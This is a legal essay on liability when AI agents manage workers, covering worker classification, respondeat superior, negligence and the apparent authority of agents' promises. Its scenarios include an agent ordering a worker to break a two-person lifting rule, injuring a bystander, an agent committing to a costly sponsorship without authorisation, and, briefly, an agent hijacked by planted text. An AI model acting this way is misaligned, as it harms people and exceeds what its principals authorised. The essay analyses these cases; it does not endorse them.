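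Federal policy has changed with each administration. The US Department of Labor issued a business-friendly contractor rule in January 2021. The Biden administration withdrew it, a Texas court reinstated it, and a new rule replaced it in 2024. In May 2025 the department told its staff to stop applying the 2024 rule. On 19 November 2026 it announced a final rule that rescinds the 2024 rule and largely restores the 2021 approach. WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) gives the effective date as 22 January 2027, so the final rule is not yet in force.

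The Department of Labor's 2024 independent contractor rule weighed six factors without ranking them. The main change in the new rule is that it has five factors and treats two as "core": control over the work, and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss (Randall, 2026, *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*). If both core factors point to the same classification, the department considers it substantially likely to be correct. Skill, permanence and integration into the hirer's production usually matter less.

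The new rule does not count a requirement to obey the law as control. The 2021 rule also excluded health and safety standards. That makes sense, because a firm that imposed a two-person lifting rule on contractors would otherwise risk turning them into employees. The exclusion does not cover an order to ignore the lifting rule.

The department's interpretation does not change state law or federal tax law, and Mercer's *Roundup* (2026), a guide for employers, notes that it does not bind courts. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights, has used its own contractor standard since June 2023. That standard may also change. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports that two Senate confirmations in August 2026 put the board in a position to reconsider its Biden-era precedents.

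### The European presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires courts and authorities to presume that a platform employs a person if the facts indicate control and direction. A platform that disagrees has to prove that the relationship is not employment (Alvarado 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). This helps workers because the company holds most of the evidence about how its software assigns jobs and punishes refusals. The directive also restricts automated decisions about workers, including the self-employed.

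The presumption of employment is weaker than it sounds. The European Commission proposed EU-wide criteria in 2021, but governments could not agree on them. According to *EU Platform Work Directive*, by the employment law firm Littler, the final text, agreed at the third attempt in March 2024, leaves the criteria largely to each member state. The presumption applies when the facts indicate control under national law, so a Dutch court could presumably still decide that an entrepreneurial driver is self-employed.

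Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, counts only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that France expected to be late and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

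In countries that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine the government. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions also worry some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing protection.

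The International Labour Organization's new treaty, Convention No. 193, covers people who work through platforms whatever their employment status, according to EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026). This avoids much of the argument over status, although the treaty also addresses correct classification. The conference adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (EPLO, 2026), but it is not yet in force.

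### Two employers at once

A worker can have more than one employer. If a staffing agency pays a packer and a warehouse directs the packer's day, both may be joint employers under American law, and each can then owe all of any unpaid wages. Federal courts commonly ask which firm hires and fires, controls schedules and conditions, sets pay and keeps employment records.

The federal joint-employer rules are also unsettled. The Labor Department has proposed a rule, which was not yet final in June 2026. *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, that the rule could cost at least 595,000 workers a combined $3.7 billion a year. The labor board has a separate test. In 2024 a Texas court struck down the board's broad 2023 version, which left a 2020 standard that requires substantial,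 direct and immediate control.

Who the employer is matters even for people who are plainly employees. In German food delivery, subcontractors employ many of the riders who carry a platform's orders. A presumption of employment does little for these riders if the subcontractor is a small firm that cannot pay. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) recommends prohibiting this arrangement by law, and the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

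An AI agent could make joint control easier to prove. A platform can say that it never dealt with the riders if its orders go through a subcontractor's manager, but not if its agent messages them directly.

It is harder to say whether the vendor is an employer. The Fair Labor Standards Act's definition of an employer includes any "person" acting directly or indirectly in an employer's interest in relation to an employee. The agent cannot be such a person, but the company that runs it could be, because the term covers companies. A vendor that sells a scheduling program and has no further role probably isn't an employer, any more than the maker of a time clock is. A vendor whose service hires, schedules, sets pay and keeps the records performs all the functions that courts consider. Pion, Andon Labs' product for running companies, seems to be moving toward that kind of service. The vendor would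 reply that its customer sets the goal and the agent acts for the customer, and this is probably the better view unless the vendor's own staff step in to make decisions.

### Ana's status

If Ana is on the firm's payroll, she is the firm's employee, even when her orders come from software. The vendor is at most a second employer.

If the agent hired her that morning, the firm will call her a contractor because she agreed a fee for a single day, could have turned the job down, and is free to work elsewhere tomorrow. But she brought no equipment, had no customers of her own, and worked on the firm's premises at the centre of its business. The agent also instructed her on how to do the work by telling her to move the pallet alone. She is much closer to the coal unloaders in *Silk* than to an Uber driver who has a car and works through three apps. The two core factors in the new federal rule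 seem to point towards employment, though the double pay gives the firm a weak argument that she could increase her earnings. Under California's ABC test she is almost certainly an employee, because moving pallets is a storage firm's usual business.

Her claim to be an employee is weaker under the traditional control test, because a one-day job for a fixed fee counts against employment. That test often governs whether the firm is liable to Ben for her carelessness, so she could be an employee when she claims her wages and a contractor when Ben sues. In England she has a good case for being a worker, but that status alone would not settle whether the firm is liable to Ben.

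The platform has a stronger case than Uber had that it is not the employer. Uber set the fares and disciplined the drivers, whereas here the storage firm's agent chose Ana, agreed the fee and gave the orders. If Ana and the firm have no written contract, a court could infer one from their conduct, as the UK judges did with Uber London. The EU presumption of employment is of limited help to her because it applies between a worker and a digital labour platform, and the storage firm directed her work.

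## Does a company answer for its AI agent as it does for its staff?

Respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for its staff, helps Ben only if someone the storage firm answers for did something wrong. He could argue that the wrongdoer was the agent, which gave the order, or a person, either Ana or the manager who set the deadline. He could also argue, without relying on this rule, that the firm itself was careless.

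### What the rule requires

Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the American rule that an employer is liable for a tort its employee commits "within the scope of employment." The claimant therefore has to show that an employee committed a tort and that the tort was connected to the job.

This rule makes an employer liable only for an employee's own tort. If a forklift driver using reasonable care hits a visitor who steps out from behind a rack, the driver has committed no tort and the employer owes nothing under this rule.

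For this purpose, an employee is someone whose principal has the right to control "the manner and means" of the work, so the control test applies here too.

It is usually easy to prove that an employee's act was part of the job. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do work the employer assigned, or anything else subject to its control. They leave it only when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve the employer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on identifying AI agents, notes that under the 1958 Restatement, conduct could also fall outside the scope of employment because it differed in kind from the authorised work or happened far from the authorised time and place.

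Lawyers describe the boundary as the difference between a detour and a frolic. "Frolic" comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who is "going on a frolic of his own." A van driver who goes two streets out of his way for a coffee is on a detour, and his employer answers for his driving. If he takes the van to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic. Breaking company rules does not by itself make a trip a frolic, since a driver who speeds is still delivering the parcels.

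English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with what the employee had authority to do. An internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

### Why employers pay, and whether the reasons hold for software

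Judges and scholars usually justify this liability without fault on the grounds that the employer controls the work, liability helps deter accidents, victims need someone who can pay, and it is fair for whoever profits from a risk to bear its cost.

A deployer has much of an employer's control over its staff, and in some respects more, since it can read every message the agent sends and forbid a whole class of orders overnight. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless argues that an employer may lack the control that respondeat superior requires, because an AI system's actions are autonomous and may be unforeseeable. That argument would also excuse employers of human staff. No employer can foresee when a driver will glance at a phone, and the rule has never required it to. A stronger objection is that a deployer holds only part of the control. The storage firm can change the agent's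 instructions but cannot retrain the model, and when a developer updates a model, thousands of deployers may find that their agents behave differently the next morning.

Deterrence also works differently for AI agents. A human foreman has reason to be careful because he could lose his job or be sued. Kolt argues that the conventional tools for keeping agents in line (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. That seems a poor reason to excuse the deployer, because if the threat of penalties doesn't affect the software, it has to reach the people who can change the software.

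*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues for extending respondeat superior to AI agents, and also argues that negligence law does little to influence how much of a risky activity people undertake. Suppose a firm's agent sends 10,000 instructions a month and, despite every reasonable precaution, one in 100,000 is a dangerous order that injures someone. That makes about one injury every ten months. A firm that pays for every wrongful order has a reason to count these injuries when it decides how much work to hand over to the agent, while a firm that pays only for its own carelessness does not, because it never pays for them.

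Outsiders also need protection because nobody in the transaction is mainly concerned with them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has sound methods for making an agent do what its user wants and no more, but has neglected the third parties who interact with the agent.

The compensation argument is stronger for software than for people. A warehouse foreman may have some savings, but an AI agent has none, and Lior calls such agents "inherently insolvent." The employer can buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers. This works less well when the deployer is small. Someone who rents an agent for a weekend to run a market stall is less able to absorb a large loss than the company that trained the model.

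The argument from profit applies almost unchanged to AI agents, since the storage firm saved a foreman's wages and hoped to get its pallets out by six. Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2022) that some corporations have already noticed the gap in the rules and are automating quickly to limit their liability. If so, the law gives companies a reason to replace people with software even where the software is no safer.

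### Why the rule does not cover the agent today

Respondeat superior nevertheless does not cover AI agents in American or English law. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises between two persons, and the agent must consent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software is not a person and does not consent. Comment e to section 1.04 classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

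The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same result in its July statement. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm, which an AI system can't be. The statement does not bind any court, but a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* predicts that the statement will be highly influential.

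So if Ben relies on the agent's conduct, he has neither a tort nor an employee to base his claim on. Nothing the agent does is a tort, because software owes nobody a duty of care. If a human foreman had texted Ana the same order, a court could easily have found the foreman negligent, and the firm would then have owed Ben compensation however carefully it had chosen and trained the foreman. Oddly, because software sent the text, Ben has to base his claim on fault somewhere else.

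### Proposals to extend the rule

Lior would close this gap by treating the AI system as an agent that can never pay damages, so that the human principal always does. Scholars have also compared AI systems to products, animals and slaves, but Lior argues that each of these comparisons involves a human who controls something that cannot itself be liable, which is already the structure of agency law.

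Lior's example is a security robot that runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping centre's car park. The centre chose the route and could monitor the robot, so it would probably be the principal. If the robot's designer already knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the two would share liability according to their ability to oversee the robot. Lior concedes that how to identify the principal remains unsolved. Because no employee is liable, the principal's liability is technically its own rather than vicarious. This makes little difference to the victim, but it may affect the principal's insurance, since some policies cover vicarious liability but not a company's primary liability.

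Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee, for liability purposes, if the company exercises substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Courts could then apply the rules they already have. In an earlier summary of the idea, Diamantis (2020) explains that both conditions protect companies, since liability would be unfair to a company that never stood to benefit and would achieve nothing if the company could not fix the algorithm.

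The storage firm would meet this test fairly clearly. It set the target, could have added the lifting rule, and stood to gain from every pallet the agent moved. The vendor might meet it as well, since it takes a fee and can change the software for all its customers. Diamantis later became more doubtful, and in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria that any such scheme should satisfy, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable software, and concludes that most available models fail them.

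Even if courts accepted the agent as a kind of employee, they would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by something that has no intentions and feels no duty. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts should hold AI systems, and the people who use them, to objective standards of conduct. The law already judges people by external standards, so a careless driver is negligent whatever the driver was thinking. The paper also argues that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

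This leaves open whose conduct the court should examine. If it compares the agent's message with what a careful foreman would have written, Ben wins easily, because no careful foreman tells a worker to break the two-person rule. If it asks whether the firm was careful in choosing, configuring and supervising the agent, Ben must again prove the firm's own fault. Ayres and Balkin's substitution principle supports the comparison with a foreman. But when they discuss false statements by chatbots, they reject the comparison with a negligent journalist and ask whether the model's designers were careless. Only the foreman standard gives Ben the case he would have had against a human supervisor, and it is also the bigger change to the law.

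In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law needs little change. They note that courts have never treated intent as a description of someone's actual mental state, and infer it or attribute it to corporations when the law requires it. In their view, doctrines such as respondeat superior already attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it. This is an attractive account of what judges could do, but it is hard to reconcile with the Restatement's definitions or the taskforce's view.

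*How to Count AIs* instead proposes that a deployer put a capable agent inside its own corporation, an "A-corp", which could hold money and be sued. Ben could then sue the A-corp, but he could recover only as much as it owned. The article acknowledges that courts might need to reach the people behind the corporation or give respondeat superior "more teeth."

### Can software go on a frolic?

If an AI agent counts as an employee, deployers will also want the exception for an employee's frolic. Lior says there is no such exception for AI, because an AI system exists only to do its principal's tasks and cannot pursue an independent course. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, disagrees and compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with one nobody approved to an employee on a frolic. In Yao's view, the user's liability then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable (liable without proof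 of fault) for designing a system that could depart from its task without checking back. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that drifts, over long conversations with a vulnerable user, into encouraging self-harm.

Most bad orders are not frolics, and Yao has a separate category for an agent that keeps the user's goal but picks a means nobody authorised. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a way to get him into Davos, so it was not a frolic. Yao compares this kind of case to hiring an independent contractor, because the user sets the result and the agent chooses the method. Liability would then tend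 to fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without spending limits or a confirmation step.

Courts would use the agent's log to check whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking. Ana's order passes the first two checks because moving the pallet alone was an unauthorised means of meeting the six o'clock deadline, not a new goal.

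The log is a sensible place to look, but the comparison with a contractor seems wrong for a business. A manager who tells a human foreman to clear the bay by six has also specified only the result. That doesn't make the foreman a contractor, because the firm can still tell him how to do the work. The storage firm has the same right over its agent. The comparison is fairer for individuals who used someone else's product, and most of Yao's examples involve them. Yao also accepts that a deployer may be liable for failing to build in limits. The storage firm is both user and deployer, so it would probably be liable under Yao's scheme too, though the argument would take more steps.

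The comparison with a frolic has a similar weakness. Morrisons escaped liability because its auditor was pursuing a purpose of his own, but an agent that malfunctions has no such purpose. If the deployer were released whenever its agent strayed badly enough, it would be least liable for the worst failures. In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a short post, Brady, a law graduate, makes a related objection to treating AI as a rogue employee, arguing that its conduct is inseparable from what the company designed.

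A hijacked agent comes closer to a true frolic, because a stranger has planted text that redirects it to serve someone else. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse.

### Does ordinary negligence already do the work?

All these proposals matter less if Ben can sue the firm for its own carelessness. In a passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, the taskforce says it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Ben would need to show that an agent under time pressure might well tell someone to cut corners on safety, which should not be difficult after the experiments at Andon Labs. He would not have to prove that anyone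 could have predicted this particular message to Ana.

The firm would also struggle to argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between the firm's carelessness and Ben's injury. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's guide to the statement, the statement compares an autonomous AI system to a child. Someone who carelessly leaves a child with matches is usually liable for the fire, even though the child struck the match deliberately.

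Breach is harder to prove. Courts would look at how the firm tested the agent, whether it took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether using AI for the job was reasonable at all. The storage firm looks vulnerable because it let software give lifting instructions without entering its own lifting rule as a fixed limit or requiring anyone to approve orders involving heavy loads. Mandagere notes that if the firm also failed to keep the agent's messages, a court may judge Ben's evidence generously and the firm's critically.

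Some scholars think this is enough. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose AI models better than the alternatives because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concludes that tort law needs refinement, not an overhaul. Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how the patient would have done with proper treatment.

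A deployer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence. If the firm had tested the agent thoroughly, entered the rule and checked samples of its messages, and the agent still sent Ana the order, Ben might be unable to prove fault. Mandagere reports that a claim may fail where a reasonable programmer would have found the failure genuinely difficult to predict. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that, according to the taskforce itself, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops.

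That group of cases will probably grow as the technology improves. Ayres and Balkin observe that users must check a model's output now, but may one day be entitled to rely on models that rarely make mistakes. As agents improve, it becomes more reasonable to leave them unsupervised, and harder for the few people they still injure to show that anyone was careless. Employers have never had this advantage with staff, because a firm is liable for a foreman's careless mistake even if his judgement had been perfect for thirty years.

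### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses part of this question. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." That description covers all the companies behind Ana's agent.

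The section removes a defence but does not create a claim, so Ben would still have to prove a duty, a breach and causation. It doesn't make the agent an employee. It expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity." The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

The exception for foreseeability may considerably weaken the rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), explained that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee, so courts may struggle to apply the usual tests of liability. A firm that can no longer argue that "the AI did it" can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the AI to do it. The second argument depends on what the firm knew and tested, but a skilled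 lawyer will recast many cases of the first as the second.

The wording on comparative fault probably helps Ben more than it appears to. A California jury can divide responsibility among several people, and defendants often try to spread it further. But an AI agent is neither a person nor an entity in the ordinary legal sense, so the firm presumably cannot reduce what it owes Ben by asking the jury to assign the agent a share of the blame.

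### When a human being is the wrongdoer

None of this affects the firm's liability for its people. Whittaker notes that an employer can be vicariously liable when a human employee acts wrongfully while using AI, and that the analysis is the same as for any other mistake at work. The manager may have acted wrongfully here. Setting a lawful deadline is not a tort, but setting it with only one worker on the bay, through software that could order people to lift things, might be. An employee's carelessness in configuring the agent might also be a tort. A company acts only through people, so much of what Ben would call the firm's own negligence will also be an employee's negligence.

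Ana may also have been careless. Ben would have to show that a reasonable worker in her position would have refused the order or waited. His case is stronger if she knew the two-person rule and could see him standing beside the pallet. An instruction from the system that runs her shift counts in her favour, though it does not excuse everything. If she was negligent and on the payroll, the firm pays, because she was doing the work it assigned. Breaking a safety rule while doing that work is not a frolic, especially when the order to break it came from the firm's own software.

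The firm's position is stronger if Ana is an independent contractor, though perhaps not by much. Small delivery companies employ many of the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels, while Amazon's software plans the routes. In 2024 a jury in Gwinnett County, Georgia, awarded about $16 million after one of these drivers hit a child, and put most of the responsibility on Amazon. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a jury can blame a company for its own failings as well as for a driver's. But it suggests that using contractors does little to protect a company whose software organises the work.

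American courts also hold hirers liable if they keep control of part of a contractor's job and injure someone by using that control carelessly. This rule fits Ben's case well because the agent didn't leave the method to Ana.

In England, vicarious liability extends to relationships that resemble employment. In 2020, however, the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not liable for sexual assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account. Ana has no business of her own, so she is closer to an employee than the doctor was, although working for only a single day weakens the resemblance.

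### Ben's claim

If Ana is an employee, Ben should succeed. He can argue that Ana, the manager or the firm was careless, and the firm pays if any of these is true. He doesn't need to persuade the court that the agent is more than a tool.

If the agent hired her that morning, his claim depends more on the firm's own fault, but he should still win on these facts. The firm gave an agent a deadline and the power to command people, but set no strict limit on how they lift. He may also persuade an American court that the firm had enough control over Ana to count as her employer, or an English court that her position was close enough to employment.

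Ben is most likely to lose if both the firm and Ana were careful. Suppose the firm had entered the rule, the agent ignored it for reasons no one can reconstruct, and Ana was new and had never heard of it. No person did anything wrong, and under current law the firm may owe Ben nothing. If a human foreman had sent the message, the firm would have owed him full compensation.

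## When is a company bound by what its AI agent says?

Ana's claim for double pay depends on whether the agent's message bound the firm, not on whether anyone was careless. In such disputes about human managers, courts have long asked whether the manager had authority, the power to make commitments that bind someone else.

### Actual and apparent authority

A principal gives an agent actual authority by telling or showing the agent what it may do. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has this authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. If a firm tells a shift manager that he may approve four hours of overtime a week, he has no actual authority to approve a fifth.

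Apparent authority protects people who cannot know what the principal told the agent. Under section 2.03, it exists when someone reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct. If the firm privately bans the manager from approving overtime and he approves some anyway, the firm has to pay the worker who stayed late, because the worker had never heard of the ban and knew only that the firm had put the manager in charge of the shift. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the person dealing with the agent reasonably believes.

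An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, states that an apparent agency relationship "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent." If a stranger texts Ana, claims to be the firm's regional director and offers her a bonus, the firm does not owe her the bonus.

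Software fits the definition of actual authority badly because the definition depends on what the agent believes, and the law does not treat programs as having beliefs. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests looking at the deployer's conduct instead. A command or permission setting would give express authority, and repeatedly letting the agent do a type of task without stepping in might give implied authority. Apparent authority is easier to extend to software because it depends on the deployer's conduct and the worker's belief. Section 2.03 also covers "an agent or other actor", although a strict court could read "actor" to mean only a person.

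### What staff can infer from the agent's position

Few firms announce exactly what an agent may promise, so staff infer it from the agent's position. If the firm calls the agent a shift manager, tells staff to take instructions from it and lets it write from a company address, workers can reasonably assume it has the powers shift managers usually have. That belief grows stronger each time the firm keeps a promise the agent made. If payroll paid three bonuses that the agent offered in October, a worker who gets a fourth offer in November has good reason to rely on it.

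A payment card shows that the firm trusted the agent with money, which is some evidence of actual authority. But Ana cannot base a belief in the agent's authority on a card she has never seen. A marketplace worker may have better grounds for that belief, because the platform may show that the agent has already deposited the fee.

A firm can also create authority through carelessness. *Ostensible authority defined*, a section of South Dakota's code, covers authority that a principal "intentionally, or by want of ordinary care, causes or allows" someone to believe the agent has. California's code uses nearly the same words. Under the Restatement's separate rule on estoppel, a firm can be liable even if it has communicated nothing. Suppose a firm ends a month-long trial of an agent, then learns that the software is still offering shifts in the firm's name. If the firm does not take reasonable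 steps to warn people, someone who turned down other work for one of those shifts may have a claim.

Whether a worker can reasonably rely on an AI agent's promise depends on what it promises. A worker can usually rely on a promise of a small bonus, because shift managers often give them, but not on a promise of a share of the company's profits, which no one would expect a shift manager to grant. For extra hours, the agent's authority often doesn't matter under American wage law, because an employer generally owes at least the legal rate for overtime it knew or should have known about, whether or not anyone approved it. Approved leave is different because the worker wants protection from discipline rather than money. If the agent grants a Friday off and the company then records an unexplained absence, the approval should count as the company's own, especially where the agent handles every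 such request.

When an AI agent interviews job applicants, as Luna did for Andon Market, they can reasonably assume that it is also authorised to make offers. But a worker who proves that an offer was binding may win little, because most American jobs are "at will", which means the employer can end them at any time. Someone who resigned from another job because of the offer may recover part of that loss. In England, a company that withdraws an offer after the applicant has accepted it breaks a contract, though damages seldom exceed pay for the notice period.

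### Treating the message as the company's own

Apparent authority treats the agent as someone separate from the firm, whose powers may not extend to a particular promise. American law also has a simpler route in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act or respond for a person without human review. Under section 14, such a program and an individual can form a contract even if nobody on the program's side knew about it. The individual accepts by taking an action that she is free to refuse and knows will lead the program to complete the deal.

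The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a website that takes orders. But in their official comment they anticipated programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to read the definition to include such programs.

On this view, the firm itself sent Ana the message, as it might send a letter. She has to show only that a reasonable person would read the message as a promise, not that it was reasonable to think the agent had authority to raise her pay. The firm then needs a defence, such as an obvious mistake. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

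English law takes a similar approach without a statute. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that a car park's owner made an offer by keeping an automatic machine ready for customers. The driver accepted by driving up to it, so the conditions on the ticket came too late to bind him.

The best-known ruling about a chatbot's statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a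 remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

Lawyers widely cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, but it is limited as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires a careless false statement, rather than on contract. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline never produced the terms it relied on.

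Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been if nobody had made the statement. Without the agent's message, Ana would have earned her normal pay and not been hurt, so this tort might help with her injury, but she would need a contract to get the double pay.

### Absurd promises

In December 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new SUV for one dollar. The dealer did not hand over the car, and would almost certainly have won if the visitor had sued, because the visitor had written the prompts that produced the agreement and knew that no dealer would make it. A person can't hold a company to what its software has written if they know, or obviously ought to know, that the company doesn't mean it.

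It is harder to decide what counts as a mistake when no human wrote the promise. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program traded at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and he had not set out to exploit anyone's error. That approach does not work well for a language model, since nobody decides its sentences in advance. In a dispute between a firm and a worker, though, the court can at least examine what the worker knew.

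### Warnings that the agent may be wrong

Many firms will add a disclaimer that the agent can make mistakes and staff should check important information. This probably achieves little, because workers still won't know which messages to doubt. The *Moffatt* tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and a worker with a deadline has less time to check than someone booking a flight. A court will have little sympathy for a firm that expects staff to obey the agent's orders but distrust its promises.

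A specific notice should work much better. If the firm tells Ana before the shift that only the payroll office, not the agent, can change her pay, she will find it hard to claim that she reasonably believed otherwise. The notice has to reach her before she accepts the agent's offer, whereas the ticket in *Thornton* came too late. It also loses force if the firm keeps honouring bonuses the agent offers.

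Changing the agent's settings does not notify workers that its authority has changed. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends only when workers can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the firm removes the agent's power over pay on Monday and tells nobody, it may still owe a bonus that the agent offers on Tuesday.

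Notices are also a company's main protection against promises that nobody at the firm has seen. A company may ratify an unauthorised promise, meaning accept it after the fact, for example by knowingly keeping the benefits. Ratification requires knowledge, so it gives workers little help when no one reads the agent's messages. But the firm also can't correct messages that no one reads, and with each shift the worker's belief that the promise was authorised becomes more reasonable.

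### Tricked agents and dangerous orders

Suppose a stranger plants text in an email that the agent reads, and the text leads the agent to offer Ana a bonus. The stranger could not enforce a promise he obtained this way, but Ana is innocent and sees an ordinary message from the usual address. Her case is close to that of a manager who believes a con artist's story and offers the bonus himself. The manager still has his authority, so the firm owes the money and can try to recover it from the con artist. The firm would instead compare the stranger to a thief who has stolen a manager's phone, since a company does not normally answer for promises by someone it never put in charge. That comparison is less close because the firm's own agent read the text and wrote the message.

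Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent, including a human employee, has to follow only the principal's lawful instructions, so Ana would have been entitled to refuse an unlawful order to break a safety rule. If she had obeyed, a court might ask whether she could really have believed that the firm wanted her to break it.

The answer should depend on whether the rule came from the firm or the law. A firm can relax its own rule, so a worker might reasonably think that the manager it appointed could too. No manager can waive a legal requirement, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of payment for breaking the law. They tend to be more willing to enforce it if the law exists to protect the person making the claim. Safety law mostly puts duties on employers, so it would be strange if the firm could use its own breach to avoid paying Ana.

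### Ana's double pay

If Ana earns $20 an hour for an eight-hour shift, the promise costs the firm an extra $160. Employers often pay a premium for urgent work, so she had no reason to think the offer was a mistake. She should therefore succeed on either route, unless the firm had told her that the agent could not change pay.

If Ana is on the payroll, the firm could also argue that she was already being paid for that shift and gave nothing in return for the extra money. In *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), an English court refused to enforce a captain's promise of extra wages to sailors who worked the ship home after two of the crew deserted, because their contracts already required them to do so. But in *Hartley v Ponsonby* (1857), the court enforced such a promise because so many men had deserted that the voyage had become dangerous, which left the remaining sailors free to refuse. Ana's case is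 closer to *Hartley*, since her job did not require her to move a heavy pallet alone. Many American courts would find the promise easier to enforce, because an at-will worker who could have left gives something in return by staying.

If the agent hired her that morning, the firm's argument that the agent lacked authority is weaker still. The firm cannot easily accept that the agent had the power to set her original fee while denying that it had the power to raise it. The platform's terms might require the parties to record any change on the site, which would give the firm a better defence.

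The firm's argument is strongest if Ana knew the two-person rule. It would say that no one could believe the firm would pay a worker to ignore its own safety policy. I expect most judges would reject this because the message came from the system the firm had put in charge of her, but the result is less certain.

### When the worker does not know who is hiring

A marketplace worker who never learns which company is behind the agent cannot rely on apparent authority, because the company has communicated nothing to her.

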